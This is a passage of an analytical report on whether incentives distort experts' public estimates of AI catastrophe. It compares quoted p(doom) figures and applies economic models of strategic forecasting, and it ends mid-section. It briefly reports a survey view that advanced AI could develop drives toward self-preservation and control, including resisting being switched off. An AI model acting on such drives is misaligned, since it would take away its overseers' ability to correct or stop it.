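# Do career, publicity, herding and funding incentives distort experts' public estimates of AI catastrophe?

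## What experts say about the probability of AI catastrophe, and how a stated number can mislead

People who work on artificial intelligence often give a number for the chance that it ends in disaster. This number is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Estimates given by company executives, scientists and campaigners in interviews, essays and social media posts range from roughly zero to above 99%.

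Many of these speakers have something at stake. Some run AI companies, and others have built public careers on warning about AI. Economists have studied a similar problem among paid forecasters, such as analysts who predict company earnings, and have found that under some conditions a forecaster does better by publishing a number she does not believe. It is hard to tell from public estimates of AI catastrophe alone whether incentives distort them in the same way, and in which direction. In this report, a person's credence is the probability she actually believes, and her stated probability is the number she gives to others.

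### One name for several outcomes

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner notes that some speakers mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover from it, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The chapter calls a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows for eventual recovery. One person might, without contradicting herself, give 3% to extinction, 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 20% to any disaster that harms a tenth of humanity, and a journalist could quote any of those numbers as her p(doom).

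Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, usually gives a range of 10% to 20%, but the outcome it refers to varies from one source to another. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by Singju Post, it was the chance that AI systems "wipe us out". In another interview, reported by Fortune, it was the chance that they "take over", which people might survive. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), the podcaster Ezra Klein described it to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as the chance of "societal collapse". Digital Watch's report on a conference session, *Are we creating alien beings?*, says Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years.

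The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome it describes. Some speakers give a chance for the next ten years, some for the period to 2100, and many give no date. If the risk were the same in every decade, 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by 2100 (1 − 0.9^7.4), while 10% by 2100 would be only about 1.4% per decade. This conversion is crude, because real risk would probably be concentrated around the arrival of some new capability, but it shows that two people who both say "10%" can disagree widely. The period can also change when an estimate is repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher's September 2026 estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as a chance of destruction by 2030.

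Elon Musk's most recent figure came from his interviewer, the editor of *The Economist*, who asked him in July 2026 whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20%. 赵's Chinese account of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈*, reports that Musk did not deny it and said he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) gave only the higher number, 20%.

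The table lists recent public figures for five prominent speakers. The dates are those of the reports, and some of the numbers are older.

| Speaker | Role | Stated probability | Outcome and horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom"; no date | Scribner, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Nobel laureate; formerly at Google | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity; "coming decades" | Constantin, October 2026 |
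| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | "Catastrophic outcome"; no date | Scribner, September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | 10–20% (did not deny it when asked) | End of humanity; no date | 赵, July 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | Founder of AMI Labs, an AI company | Below 0.01% | "Doom"; no date | Grey and Segerie, September 2025 |

The decimal places in these estimates deserve little trust. Yampolskiy's figure is 99.99% in Scribner's article, 99.9% in Grey and Segerie's list and 99% in Field's 2025 survey paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. These look like the same opinion, but they correspond to a one in 10,000, one in 1,000 or one in 100 chance of avoiding catastrophe. In odds, the highest figure is about 100 times the lowest, whereas the top of Hinton's 10% to 20% range is 2.25 times the bottom. LeCun told followers on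 X that any guess is a wild one and that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton agrees that such estimates are guesses, telling CNN in August 2026 that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess."

### How an incentive can reach the public record

Take an invented expert, Vera, whose credence in an AI catastrophe is 10%.

Vera might misreport her estimate. She might say 25% because a television producer wants someone alarming, or 2% because her employer is about to raise money, while still believing 10%. The distortion is the difference between the number she states and the one she believes. It is misreporting even if her motive is admirable, for instance if she thinks a higher number will save lives.

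The incentive might instead change the belief itself. Vera joins an AI company, acquires shares and friends there, and finds the reassuring arguments a little more persuasive each year. Eventually her credence is 4%, and she sincerely reports it. This is motivated belief, and it can happen without money. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that part of him had resisted studying the question because he feared the moral responsibilities that a high answer would bring. He compares this with never having read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation*, after someone told him that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. Gowers avoided forming a belief rather than distorting one, but the effect on his public statements would have been much the same, in that he would have expressed less concern.

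The remaining possibility is a selection effect, which moves the public average without changing what anyone believes or making anyone misreport it. Suppose Vera believes 10% and says so, and her two equally candid colleagues believe 1% and 50%. The average of the three is about 20%. If the colleague at 1% finds the subject too silly to discuss with journalists, the average on record rises to 30%. If instead the colleague at 50% cannot get a job in the field, it falls to 5.5%. Amodei (2026) describes a process of this kind in *The Adolescence of Technology*. His impression is that when worry about AI peaked, in 2023 and 2024, social media lifted some of the "least sensible voices" above people who had thought about the risks soberly for years; those voices may nevertheless have been sincere.

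An anonymous questionnaire removes much of the reason to misreport, but it does not correct for motivated belief, because respondents still report the credence they hold. It also cannot capture the views of people who left the field or did not respond.

Four mechanisms could produce these effects. A career concern is a forecaster's interest in how a forecast affects her future jobs and standing. A publicity motive arises when she is rewarded for being noticed, which favours numbers that stand out. Herding means moving a stated number closer to other people's than one's information justifies, and the opposite move, away from the consensus, is called exaggeration. Employer and funding ties give a forecaster reason to prefer the number that suits whoever pays her.

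Most of what economists know about these mechanisms comes from forecasts that can soon be checked against events, such as analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Forecasts of AI catastrophe may never reach that point, which forecasters call resolution. If the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to check them. Humanity reaching 2100 in good health would not prove a 10% estimate wrong, and a p(doom) without a date can never be proved wrong. Huang has said that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong, but events cannot yet have disproved Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

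No one scores experts' p(doom) estimates against outcomes by a fixed rule. An AI expert who shades her estimate therefore has no accuracy record to damage, unlike an analyst whose forecasts are scored.

Many of the best-known estimates come from people who work for AI companies or campaign on AI risk, and campaigners in particular may choose a number for its effect on policy or public opinion. Hinton has been open about wanting an effect. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. In the Chinese report of the same interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he adds that the purpose of giving a number is to show that the risk is serious. That does not make the number insincere. But his argument would still hold if his figure were much lower, since few people would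 board a bus with a 3% chance of crashing either, so listeners learn less about his credence from the number than they might expect.

### Inflated, deflated or sincere

Critics of the high numbers say that alarm pays. Huang calls the 10% figure "not grounded on science" and has suggested, according to Scribner, that some talk of doom serves to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry. Shendruk thinks it a safe bet that somebody benefits when insiders warn of extinction, because the warning draws attention away from the harm AI does now and from those who profit by it. On this view public estimates sit above what the speakers believe, or the media select the people with the highest ones. (Huang's company sells the chips on which AI runs, so he has a stake of his own in how worried the public is.)

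Others hold that the public numbers are too low because researchers who talk about extinction may look like cranks or embarrass their employers. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the media while voicing fear in private. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes Amodei more bluntly saying, "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

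Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, remarks that Anthropic's new shareholders cannot complain that Amodei failed to warn them. A sceptic can take his warnings as advertising for a powerful product, but a believer can answer that a chief executive who tells investors his product may end humanity is speaking against his interest.

Comparing experts' public estimates with what they say in private would help, but there is little evidence to use. Senator Ted Cruz has said that Elon Musk told him 10% to 20%, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). That matches Musk's public range, which slightly supports the view that his public estimate is sincere. But Musk may not have been candid with a senator, and he had good reason to repeat a number he was already known for.

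The third position is that most experts say roughly what they think, and their numbers differ because they disagree. LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, yet the two disagree about whether people will be able to build AI systems that stay obedient. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he had emailed, and found that their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate catastrophic risk. Those in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. An expert who merely picked a convenient number would not need such a connected set of views.

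Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. He takes this to mean that clearer explanation would help. Yet Gowers's kind of avoidance would produce the same correlation, since people who would rather not worry don't read books that might worry them. Coherent, sincere answers are evidence against misreporting, but they don't rule out motivated belief or selection.

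### Whether there is a credence behind the number

All of these positions assume that an expert has a credence that her public estimate may or may not match. Some critics doubt that she does. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of AI extinction have no special knowledge, evidence or models to make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. This criticism is about reliability, and a person can sincerely hold an unreliable belief. A more radical objection is that many researchers distrust abstract argument so much that they don't consider extinction by AI as a possible outcome at all. They would give a percentage if asked, but it wouldn't reflect a lasting belief, and they might give a different one next month. It makes no sense to accuse such researchers of misreporting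 their credence, because they don't have one.

Hinton's remarks give this objection some support. His range has stayed the same while the outcome attached to it has varied from takeover to extinction. He also told the BBC in September 2026 that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. The total probability can stay fixed while the expected date changes, but it could also be that only the phrase "10 to 20%" has remained stable. Hinton does rule out some numbers, though. In the same interview he said that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody knows how to make a proper one, and that an answer of 1% would be foolish. He seems to accept a wide range of numbers without favoring any one of them.

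A range like that gives incentives more room to affect the number an expert states. If Vera's honest view were "somewhere between 2% and 30%", she could say 5% to her company's board and 25% to a newspaper without stating a number she rejected. To detect this, someone would have to ask her the same question, with the same outcome and date, in front of each audience.

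## Economic models of forecasters who care about more than accuracy

An economist who forecasts growth for a bank may earn more if clients think she is well informed, if newspapers quote her, or if her forecast helps the bank sell something. None of these is quite the same as a reward for accuracy, and economists have worked out what each would lead her to publish. Five models cover the main cases. They predict distortions in different directions, so the effect on an expert's forecast depends heavily on which reward the expert faces. All five concern questions whose answers eventually become known, and some of the results change when nobody ever observes an outcome.

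### Wanting to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, consider a forecaster who wants people to believe that her information is good. Everyone starts with the same rough expectation of the quantity she is predicting, which economists call the prior. It has mean m and precision v, where precision is one divided by the variance, so a high v means that people already feel fairly sure. The forecaster also has private evidence, her signal s, which equals the true value plus a random error and has precision t. Her best estimate is a weighted average of the two:

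honest forecast = (v·m + t·s) / (v + t)

Suppose she measures growth in points above or below its usual rate, so m = 0, and that v and t both equal 1. Her own analysis gives an estimate of 4. Her analysis and the prior get equal weight, so her honest forecast is 2.

Her clients see only her forecast and, later, actual growth, and they judge the quality of her analysis from these. If they assume she is honest, they can infer from these numbers that her signal was twice her forecast. So if she publishes 2, they infer a signal of 4. But she expects growth of about 2, so she expects them to conclude that her analysis was off by about two points. If she publishes 1 instead, they infer a signal of 2, which matches the growth she expects. This reduces the expected squared error that clients will find in her analysis from 4.5 to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 is uncertainty about growth that she can't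 remove. She therefore shades her forecast towards the prior. In general, her best deviation from honesty is to put a weight of (t/(v + t))² on her signal instead of t/(v + t), which here means a quarter instead of a half.

A forecast of 2 has the smallest expected error, so the expert does not move away from it for fear of being wrong. She gives up some accuracy to look as if her private evidence needed no correcting. She shades her forecast toward what her audience already expects, so an alarmed expert would lower her number in front of a calm audience, and a calm expert would raise hers in front of an alarmed one.

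This only works on trusting clients. If they learned to read a forecast of 1 as a signal of 4, she would publish 0.5 to pass for someone with a signal of 2. Once they expected that, she would publish 0.25. Any rule that lets clients work out her exact signal gives her a reason to misstate it, so no such rule can last.

Vague language can persist in equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing only her own behaviour. In the simplest informative equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether her signal was above or below the prior mean, so a forecaster whose signal was 4 and one whose signal was 0.1 both say "above". Clients translate her answer into an estimate of m ± √(2t/(πv(v + t))), which is 0.56 or −0.56 with these numbers. Because 0.56 is the average honest forecast of everyone who says "above", clients who use it make no systematic mistake, but they lose precision. The mean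 squared error of their estimate is about 0.68, compared with 0.5 for an honest forecast and 1 for no forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen note the paradox that wanting to seem a good forecaster makes her a poor one.

The distortion arises because clients judge the evidence behind her forecast. It disappears if they commit in advance to grading her by the distance between her forecast and the outcome, since she then does best by publishing her honest forecast, 2. She also has no motive to shade her forecast if there is no prior expectation to shade it towards, or if her signal is perfect.

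The model assumes that the forecaster knows no more about her own talent than her clients do. If she does know more, she may have a reason to exaggerate. Forecasters with precise information stray further from the prior on average, so a good forecaster can advertise her talent with a bold number, and a bad one can imitate her. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, explain that her choice depends on how sure people already are of the outcome. She still shades her forecast towards the middle when they are very unsure, but exaggerates when they are fairly sure, because she then gains more from standing apart.

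Unlike growth, which can take any value, a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, analyse a yes-or-no version in which a forecaster who doesn't know her own ability can have a reason to hide bad news. Suppose everyone initially gives a disaster a 10% chance, and the forecaster's evidence points the right way 80% of the time. Alarming evidence should raise her estimate to 31% (0.08/0.26), and reassuring evidence should lower it to about 3%. But even at 31%, the disaster probably won't happen, so if she wants her evidence to look right, she does better to claim it was reassuring. Her audience understands this, so it ignores what she says and keeps its estimate at 10%.

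With evidence of this quality, honest reporting is possible only if the shared prior is between 20% and 80%. More reliable evidence widens this range. So when most people think an event is unlikely, concern for her reputation can keep an expert from passing on a warning even when her credence has tripled. This case is extreme because she cares only about her reputation. She would be more forthcoming if she also had some direct concern for accuracy or for the people at risk.

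### Winner-take-all contests

Newspapers and magazines often rank forecasters. The *Wall Street Journal* has run a contest twice a year and written up the winner, and even without prize money the publicity can be worth a lot. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of such a contest, whoever comes closest to the outcome takes the prize and anyone who ties shares it. When there are very many entrants, a forecaster's expected prize is proportional to

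(probability that the outcome equals her forecast) / (share of rivals who would also have named it)

Suppose the same forecaster, with a signal of 4 and a best estimate of 2, faces only honest rivals. They each give half their weight to the prior of 0, so few of them publish a high number even in years when growth is high. If she moves her forecast from 2 to 3, her chance of being right falls by 63%, but the number of rivals who would share the prize with her falls by 92%, so her expected prize rises to about four and a half times what it was. The forecast that maximizes her expected prize is 4, which is her raw signal with no allowance for the prior.

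Her rivals can make the same calculation. As they move outwards too, the extreme numbers become more crowded and she has less to gain from going there. The contest settles down when everyone puts the weight

C = (√(t² + 4vt) − t) / (2v)

on her own signal and the remainder on the prior. With v and t both equal to 1, C is about 0.62, compared with an honest weight of 0.5, and the forecaster publishes 2.47.

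The contest makes forecasters exaggerate, but no information is lost. A reader who knows the rule can divide 2.47 by 0.62 to recover the signal of 4, then halve that to get the honest forecast of 2. Readers who take 2.47 at face value are misled, whereas clients in the reputation equilibrium get a correct but imprecise impression.

Most forecasters presumably care about both their reputation and the prize. Marinovic and colleagues model this by multiplying the reputation payoff, raised to the power δ, by the contest payoff, raised to the power 1 − δ. With the numbers used so far, the forecaster exaggerates if δ is below 20% and shades if it is above. At a δ of one third, for example, she publishes 1.46. From 50% upwards, reputation matters so much that a precise forecast is no longer credible, and she can only use vague language. These percentages depend on how the model measures the payoffs,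 so the 20% threshold shouldn't be applied to real forecasters. She is honest only at the one value of δ where the two incentives cancel, so an unbiased number may come from someone who has strong motives to mislead in both directions.

### Publicity shared among those who were right

In the contest, forecasters disagree partly because they have different evidence. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999), the forecasters all have the same information and beliefs, but they still publish different predictions.

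The reason is how the press treats them. *Business Week* used to print a photograph of the economist whose forecast for the previous year had been most accurate and name her firm. The newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner for its winner. When President Clinton nominated Lawrence Meyer to the board of the Federal Reserve in 1996, newspapers mentioned that his firm had twice topped the *Blue Chip* rankings. Laster and colleagues point out that reporters have little reason to name the worst forecasters, who might stop taking part if they did. A bold prediction can thus win attention if it comes true and attract little bad publicity if it doesn't.

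In the model, employers pay a forecaster partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity she brings in. If she predicts the value x, her expected wage is

base wage − a·(μ − x)² + b·P·f(x)/n(x)

Here μ is the mean of the outcomes that everyone thinks possible, f(x) is the probability everyone assigns to outcome x, and n(x) is the number of forecasters who predict x. P is the value of the publicity, which the forecasters who were right share equally. The weights a and b measure how much the forecaster's employer cares about accuracy and publicity, respectively.

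Suppose 100 forecasters care only about publicity, a prize shared equally by those who predict correctly. Each must say whether a disaster will happen next year, and all believe the chance is 10%. If all 100 predicted no disaster, each would have a 90% chance of a hundredth of the prize, while anyone who switched would have a 10% chance of the whole prize. Forecasters therefore switch until ten predict the disaster. Each of those ten then has a 10% chance of a tenth of the prize, and each of the other ninety has a 90% chance of a ninetieth, so everyone's expected share is 1%.

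At any other split, some forecasters would gain by changing their prediction. If five predicted the disaster, each could expect 2% of P, and each of the others just under 1%. If twenty did, the figures would be 0.5% and just over 1.1%. Laster and colleagues prove more generally that when only publicity matters, n(x) = N·f(x), where n(x) is the number of forecasters predicting outcome x, N is the total number of forecasters, and f(x) is the probability they all privately assign to x. The distribution of predictions therefore matches the forecasters' shared private beliefs.

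A journalist who interviews one of the ten forecasters who predict disaster will hear a confident prediction from someone who thinks the chance is only 10%. Counting all 100 predictions would reveal that shared belief, because 10% of them predict disaster. The predictions are informative only as a group, so the distortion arises when the press reports individual ones.

These forecasters name an outcome, whereas AI experts usually state a probability, but this difference matters less than it might seem. If the 100 forecasters had to give percentages and the prize went to whoever was closest, ten would say 100% and ninety would say 0%, because anyone who said 10% would lose whatever happened.

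A concern for accuracy moves forecasters back towards the consensus. If predicting the disaster also reduced a forecaster's pay by an average of 1% of P, only about five of the 100 would predict it. Employers differ in how much they reward accuracy relative to publicity, and Laster and colleagues show that the forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity will make the predictions furthest from the consensus. In the example, the five would come from the firms that most need newspaper coverage. The share of forecasters predicting disaster would then be lower than the 10% probability they all assign to it, so counting predictions would understate the risk.

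### Being wrong in company

In the models so far, the order in which forecasters speak has not mattered. It does in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), where managers decide one after another whether to invest and worry about how the labour market will judge them. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and neither the managers nor the market know which. Smart managers get informative signals about whether the investment will pay, while dumb ones get noise. The crucial assumption is that smart managers tend to get the same signal because they observe parts of the same evidence, so misleading evidence misleads them all.

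Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sets out the formulas for a simple case in which two smart managers always get identical signals. Say that each manager has a 50% chance of being smart, that a smart manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and that the investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. The first manager follows her own signal. If the market believes that the second does too, it will then give these chances that the second manager is smart:

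| The second manager | was right | was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| agreed with the first | 65% | 46% |
| disagreed with the first | 53% | 13% |

The second manager loses four points of reputation if both managers are wrong, and 37 if only she is. When both are wrong, observers in the market can suppose that two competent people faced a surprise they could not have foreseen, but when only she is wrong, observers can compare her with a colleague who was right. Disagreeing hurts her reputation even when she is right, because two smart managers would have agreed, so at least one of these two must be dumb.

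Now suppose the first manager declines to invest, and the second gets a favourable signal. The two signals cancel out, so she thinks success and failure equally likely. If she follows her own signal, she can expect the market to put her chance of being smart at 33%, the average of 53% and 13%. If she copies her colleague, she can expect 56%, so she copies. Once the market expects her to copy, it learns nothing from her decision about her private evidence, and her reputation stays at 50% whatever happens.

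Keynes wrote in 1936 that failing conventionally hurts a reputation less than succeeding unconventionally. The effect is milder in this example, where being right alone (53%) is still better for a manager's reputation than being wrong together (46%). The second manager conforms because she can't be sure of being right, and being wrong alone would hurt her reputation so much.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this result required smart managers' errors to be correlated. In a comment on their paper, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that the correlation is needed only when the market's prior is evenly split between the two outcomes. A lopsided prior is enough to produce the result, for the same reason that it suppressed the warning in the yes-or-no example above.

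Suppose that everyone gives a disaster a 30% chance, and that two experts speak in turn, each with independent evidence that is right 80% of the time. The first has reassuring evidence. She reports it, because 30% is within the range where honesty is possible, and the shared estimate falls to about 10%. The second has alarming evidence. Alone, it would have raised her estimate from 30% to 63%, but her colleague's equally reliable evidence cancels it, so her honest estimate is 30%. However, the audience now puts the chance at about 10%, and at that level an expert who cares only about her reputation cannot credibly sound an alarm, so she repeats what her colleague said.

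Only part of the change in her estimate is reputational herding. She goes from 63% to 30% because she learned something from a colleague, and from 30% to 10% to protect her reputation. The two steps look the same to an outside observer. Ottaviani and Sørensen distinguish reputational herding from statistical herding, in which later speakers copy earlier ones because the accumulated evidence outweighs their own. Agreement among experts therefore does not by itself show that any of them is misreporting.

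The order of speakers matters in this example. If the first expert had reported alarming evidence, the shared estimate would have risen to 63%, which is within the honest range, and the second expert could have reported her evidence honestly whichever way it pointed. When a disaster initially seems fairly unlikely, early reassurance suppresses later disagreement more easily than early alarm does.

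*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a later model of decision makers in firms, adds that people with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome hurts them less. Herding becomes more likely when experts' information is highly correlated, as it probably is in a small field whose members read the same papers.

### Serving an employer, a client or a cause

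Many forecasters care what people do with their forecasts, but all these models assume they don't. A stock analyst may win banking business for her firm by being optimistic about a company that is about to raise money, and a government may benefit if voters expect good times. An advocacy motive works in the same way, except that the forecaster wants to help a cause rather than a client. Marinovic and colleagues model this as a reward for leaning in one direction, which shifts the forecast by a constant amount.

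If the constant were fixed, it would do little harm. Suppose Vera, the invented expert with a credence of 10%, always adds ten percentage points because her organisation wants people to worry more. Listeners who know this can subtract ten points from the 20% she states to get her credence.

But Vera added the ten points in order to change what listeners believe. If they subtract ten, she has a reason to add twenty. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, work out where this ends when a better-informed sender can say anything at no cost and the receiver knows that their interests differ. The sender ends up revealing only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them; the theorem itself stands.)

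A standard example, with numbers chosen for this case, shows how much information gets through. Before Vera speaks, listeners think her credence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. She wants them to end up ten points above her true credence, they want to match it, and both sides find larger misses worse. Vera can then credibly send at most two messages, "below 30%" and "above 30%". Listeners who hear the first settle on 15%, the middle of that range, and those who hear the second settle on 65%.

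If Vera's credence is 10%, she wants her listeners to believe 20%. She says "below 30%" because they will then estimate 15%, which is closer to her target than the 65% they would estimate if she said "above 30%". The boundary is at 30% because at that credence her target would be 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. If she wanted to move listeners by only five points, she could credibly report one of three ranges, with boundaries at about 13% and 47%. If she wanted to move them by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from what she said. An audience that knows about a bias can avoid being misled on average, but it cannot recover the forecaster's exact credence, and it learns less when the bias is larger.

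Real experts give exact numbers, and listeners seem to learn from them. One explanation is that experts are deterred from misreporting because they dislike lying and someone may later check. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty for lying to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that nearly every sender inflates her report, and that the receiver knows this and adjusts for it. The arithmetic is simplest on a scale with no upper limit. Suppose Vera wants her listeners' estimate to be b points above her own credence, and misstating that credence bothers her k times as much as an equal gap between their estimate and the one she wants. She then inflates her number by b/k. If b is ten points, she adds ten when k is 1 and only two when k is 5. The listeners subtract the same amount and learn her credence exactly.

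Vera gains nothing by inflating her estimate, but she can't safely stop. If everyone expects advocates to add ten points, listeners will take a candid advocate's 15% to mean 5%. Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, and Kartik shows that on a bounded scale, reports pile up at the top, where the audience can no longer tell one sender from another. A known campaigner's estimate of 99% would therefore be less informative than its precision suggests.

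All of this assumes that listeners know the direction of the speaker's bias. With AI companies they often don't, because an executive might gain from either alarm or calm. Suppose an executive says 20%, and his listeners think he is equally likely to have added ten points or subtracted ten, so that his actual credence is 10% or 30%. Their best estimate of his credence is still 20%, but they are much less confident in it. Other listeners don't know about the bias and take the number literally, which gives him a reason to keep distorting it.

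In the first four models, the forecaster is rewarded only after the outcome is known, because her reward depends on how her forecast compares with it. By contrast, an employer, client or campaign can benefit as soon as the audience believes her.

| Model | Source | What the forecaster is rewarded for | Predicted direction of the stated forecast | Does the payoff depend on the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
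| Reputation | Ottaviani and Sørensen | Seeming to have precise private information | Towards the prior if the audience expects honesty; vague but unshaded if it doesn't; away from the prior if she knows her own ability and the prior is firm | Yes |
| Winner-take-all contest | Ottaviani and Sørensen | Coming closer than every rival | Away from the prior, towards her own signal | Yes |
| Shared publicity | Laster and colleagues | Being right when few others are | Spread across the possible outcomes, with publicity-seekers furthest out | Yes |
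| Career herding | Scharfstein and Stein | Seeming smart in comparison with colleagues | Towards whoever spoke first | Yes |
| Employer, client or cause | Crawford and Sobel | Moving the audience's belief | Towards the sponsor's interest if the audience is trusting; vague if it knows the bias and talk is free | No |

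## What the models predict when the outcome is never observed

Of these five models, only the one about employers, clients and causes applies unchanged if the outcome is never observed, as may happen with AI catastrophe. The contest model fails completely, because without an outcome no one can win the prize for coming closest, and the prize was the motive to exaggerate. The reputation and publicity models still apply in altered forms.

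### Reputation without a track record

An expert can still gain or lose standing, but her audience has to judge her by something other than results, such as what it already believes. The economist whose signal was 4 when everyone expected 0 lowered her forecast from 2 to 1 because clients would check her evidence against actual growth. If no one ever published the growth figures, trusting clients could compare her evidence only with their own expectation. She would then do best to publish 0, which hides her evidence completely.

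Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) applies this kind of inference to news outlets. A reader who is unsure how good an outlet is will rate it more highly when its reports fit what she already thought. This is reasonable, since good sources are right more often than bad ones and she thinks her own view is probably right. But it gives outlets a reason to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs, and the slant can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when readers receive independent evidence of what happened.

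The yes-or-no disaster example shows roughly how much such evidence matters. (The numbers apply Gentzkow and Shapiro's reasoning but do not come from their paper.) Suppose again that everyone gives a disaster a 10% chance. An expert is equally likely to be excellent, with evidence that is always right, or ordinary, with evidence that is right 60% of the time, and neither she nor her audience knows which. If the audience expects her to report honestly and never learns the outcome, an alarming report lowers its estimate of the chance that she is excellent from 50% to 19%, while a reassuring report raises it to 61%.

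The audience reacts this way whatever evidence the expert has, so an expert with alarming evidence does better by reassuring. When the audience learned the outcome, evidence of this average quality allowed honest reporting as long as the shared prior was between 20% and 80%. If the audience never learns the outcome, honest reporting is possible only when the prior is exactly 50%, where neither report fits the audience's expectations better. But if the audience might learn the outcome, honesty is possible at other priors. At a prior of 30%, for example, an expert with alarming evidence will report honestly if the audience has at least a 51% chance of finding out what happened.

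The direction of the slant depends on what the audience already believes. If the audience gives disaster a 90% chance, the figures swap places, and a reassuring report cuts the expert's standing to 19%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think something like this happens among AI safety researchers, for whom claiming a high p(doom) seems to have become a way to signal identity and commitment. An expert who wants the respect of both that community and a sceptical public has reason to give each a different number.

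Investors also have to judge before the outcome is known. In *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors*, Brandenburger and Polak (1996) show that managers who care about today's share price may make the choices the stock market favours, even when they have better information than the market. An AI executive whose investors think catastrophe is far-fetched would have the same reason to agree with them.

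The prediction changes if the expert knows how good her evidence is. Marinovic and colleagues discuss a 1996 model by Prendergast and Stole in which the market sees only a manager's decisions, never their results, and each manager knows the precision of her own information. These managers exaggerate for the same reason as forecasters who know their own talent. When the same manager decides repeatedly about an unchanging question, the model predicts "impetuous youngsters and jaded old-timers". Young managers overreact to new evidence, while older ones resist changing their decisions because a large change would suggest that their earlier information was poor. In the case of AI, a newcomer would gain from giving an extreme p(doom), and someone who has given the same number for years would gain from not changing it. So even when the outcome is never observed, concern for reputation can push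 estimates in either direction, depending on how much experts know about their own ability.

An audience can also compare experts with one another. In the career-herding example, a manager who was certain that her colleague was wrong had a reason to disagree, because the market would think more highly of her if she alone was right than if both were wrong. If the market never learns who was right, she can't be vindicated. It then puts the chance that she is smart at 60% if she agrees with her colleague and 33% if she disagrees, however sure she is.

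When forecasts can't be checked against results, people may rely on the forecaster's credentials instead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% in a post on X that Shendruk quoted. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, will take a number from someone with that title to be an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Credentials were a poor guide even on more ordinary questions. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, so they can't all have been right. An expert also keeps her title whether she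 says 1% or 50%, so the title gives her no reason to say what she believes.

### Attention paid at once

In Laster and colleagues' model, the press rewards only forecasters who turn out to be right. That is why exactly ten of 100 publicity-seekers predicted a disaster when all of them believed it had a 10% chance. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, changes only this assumption, so that the press quotes people as soon as they speak.

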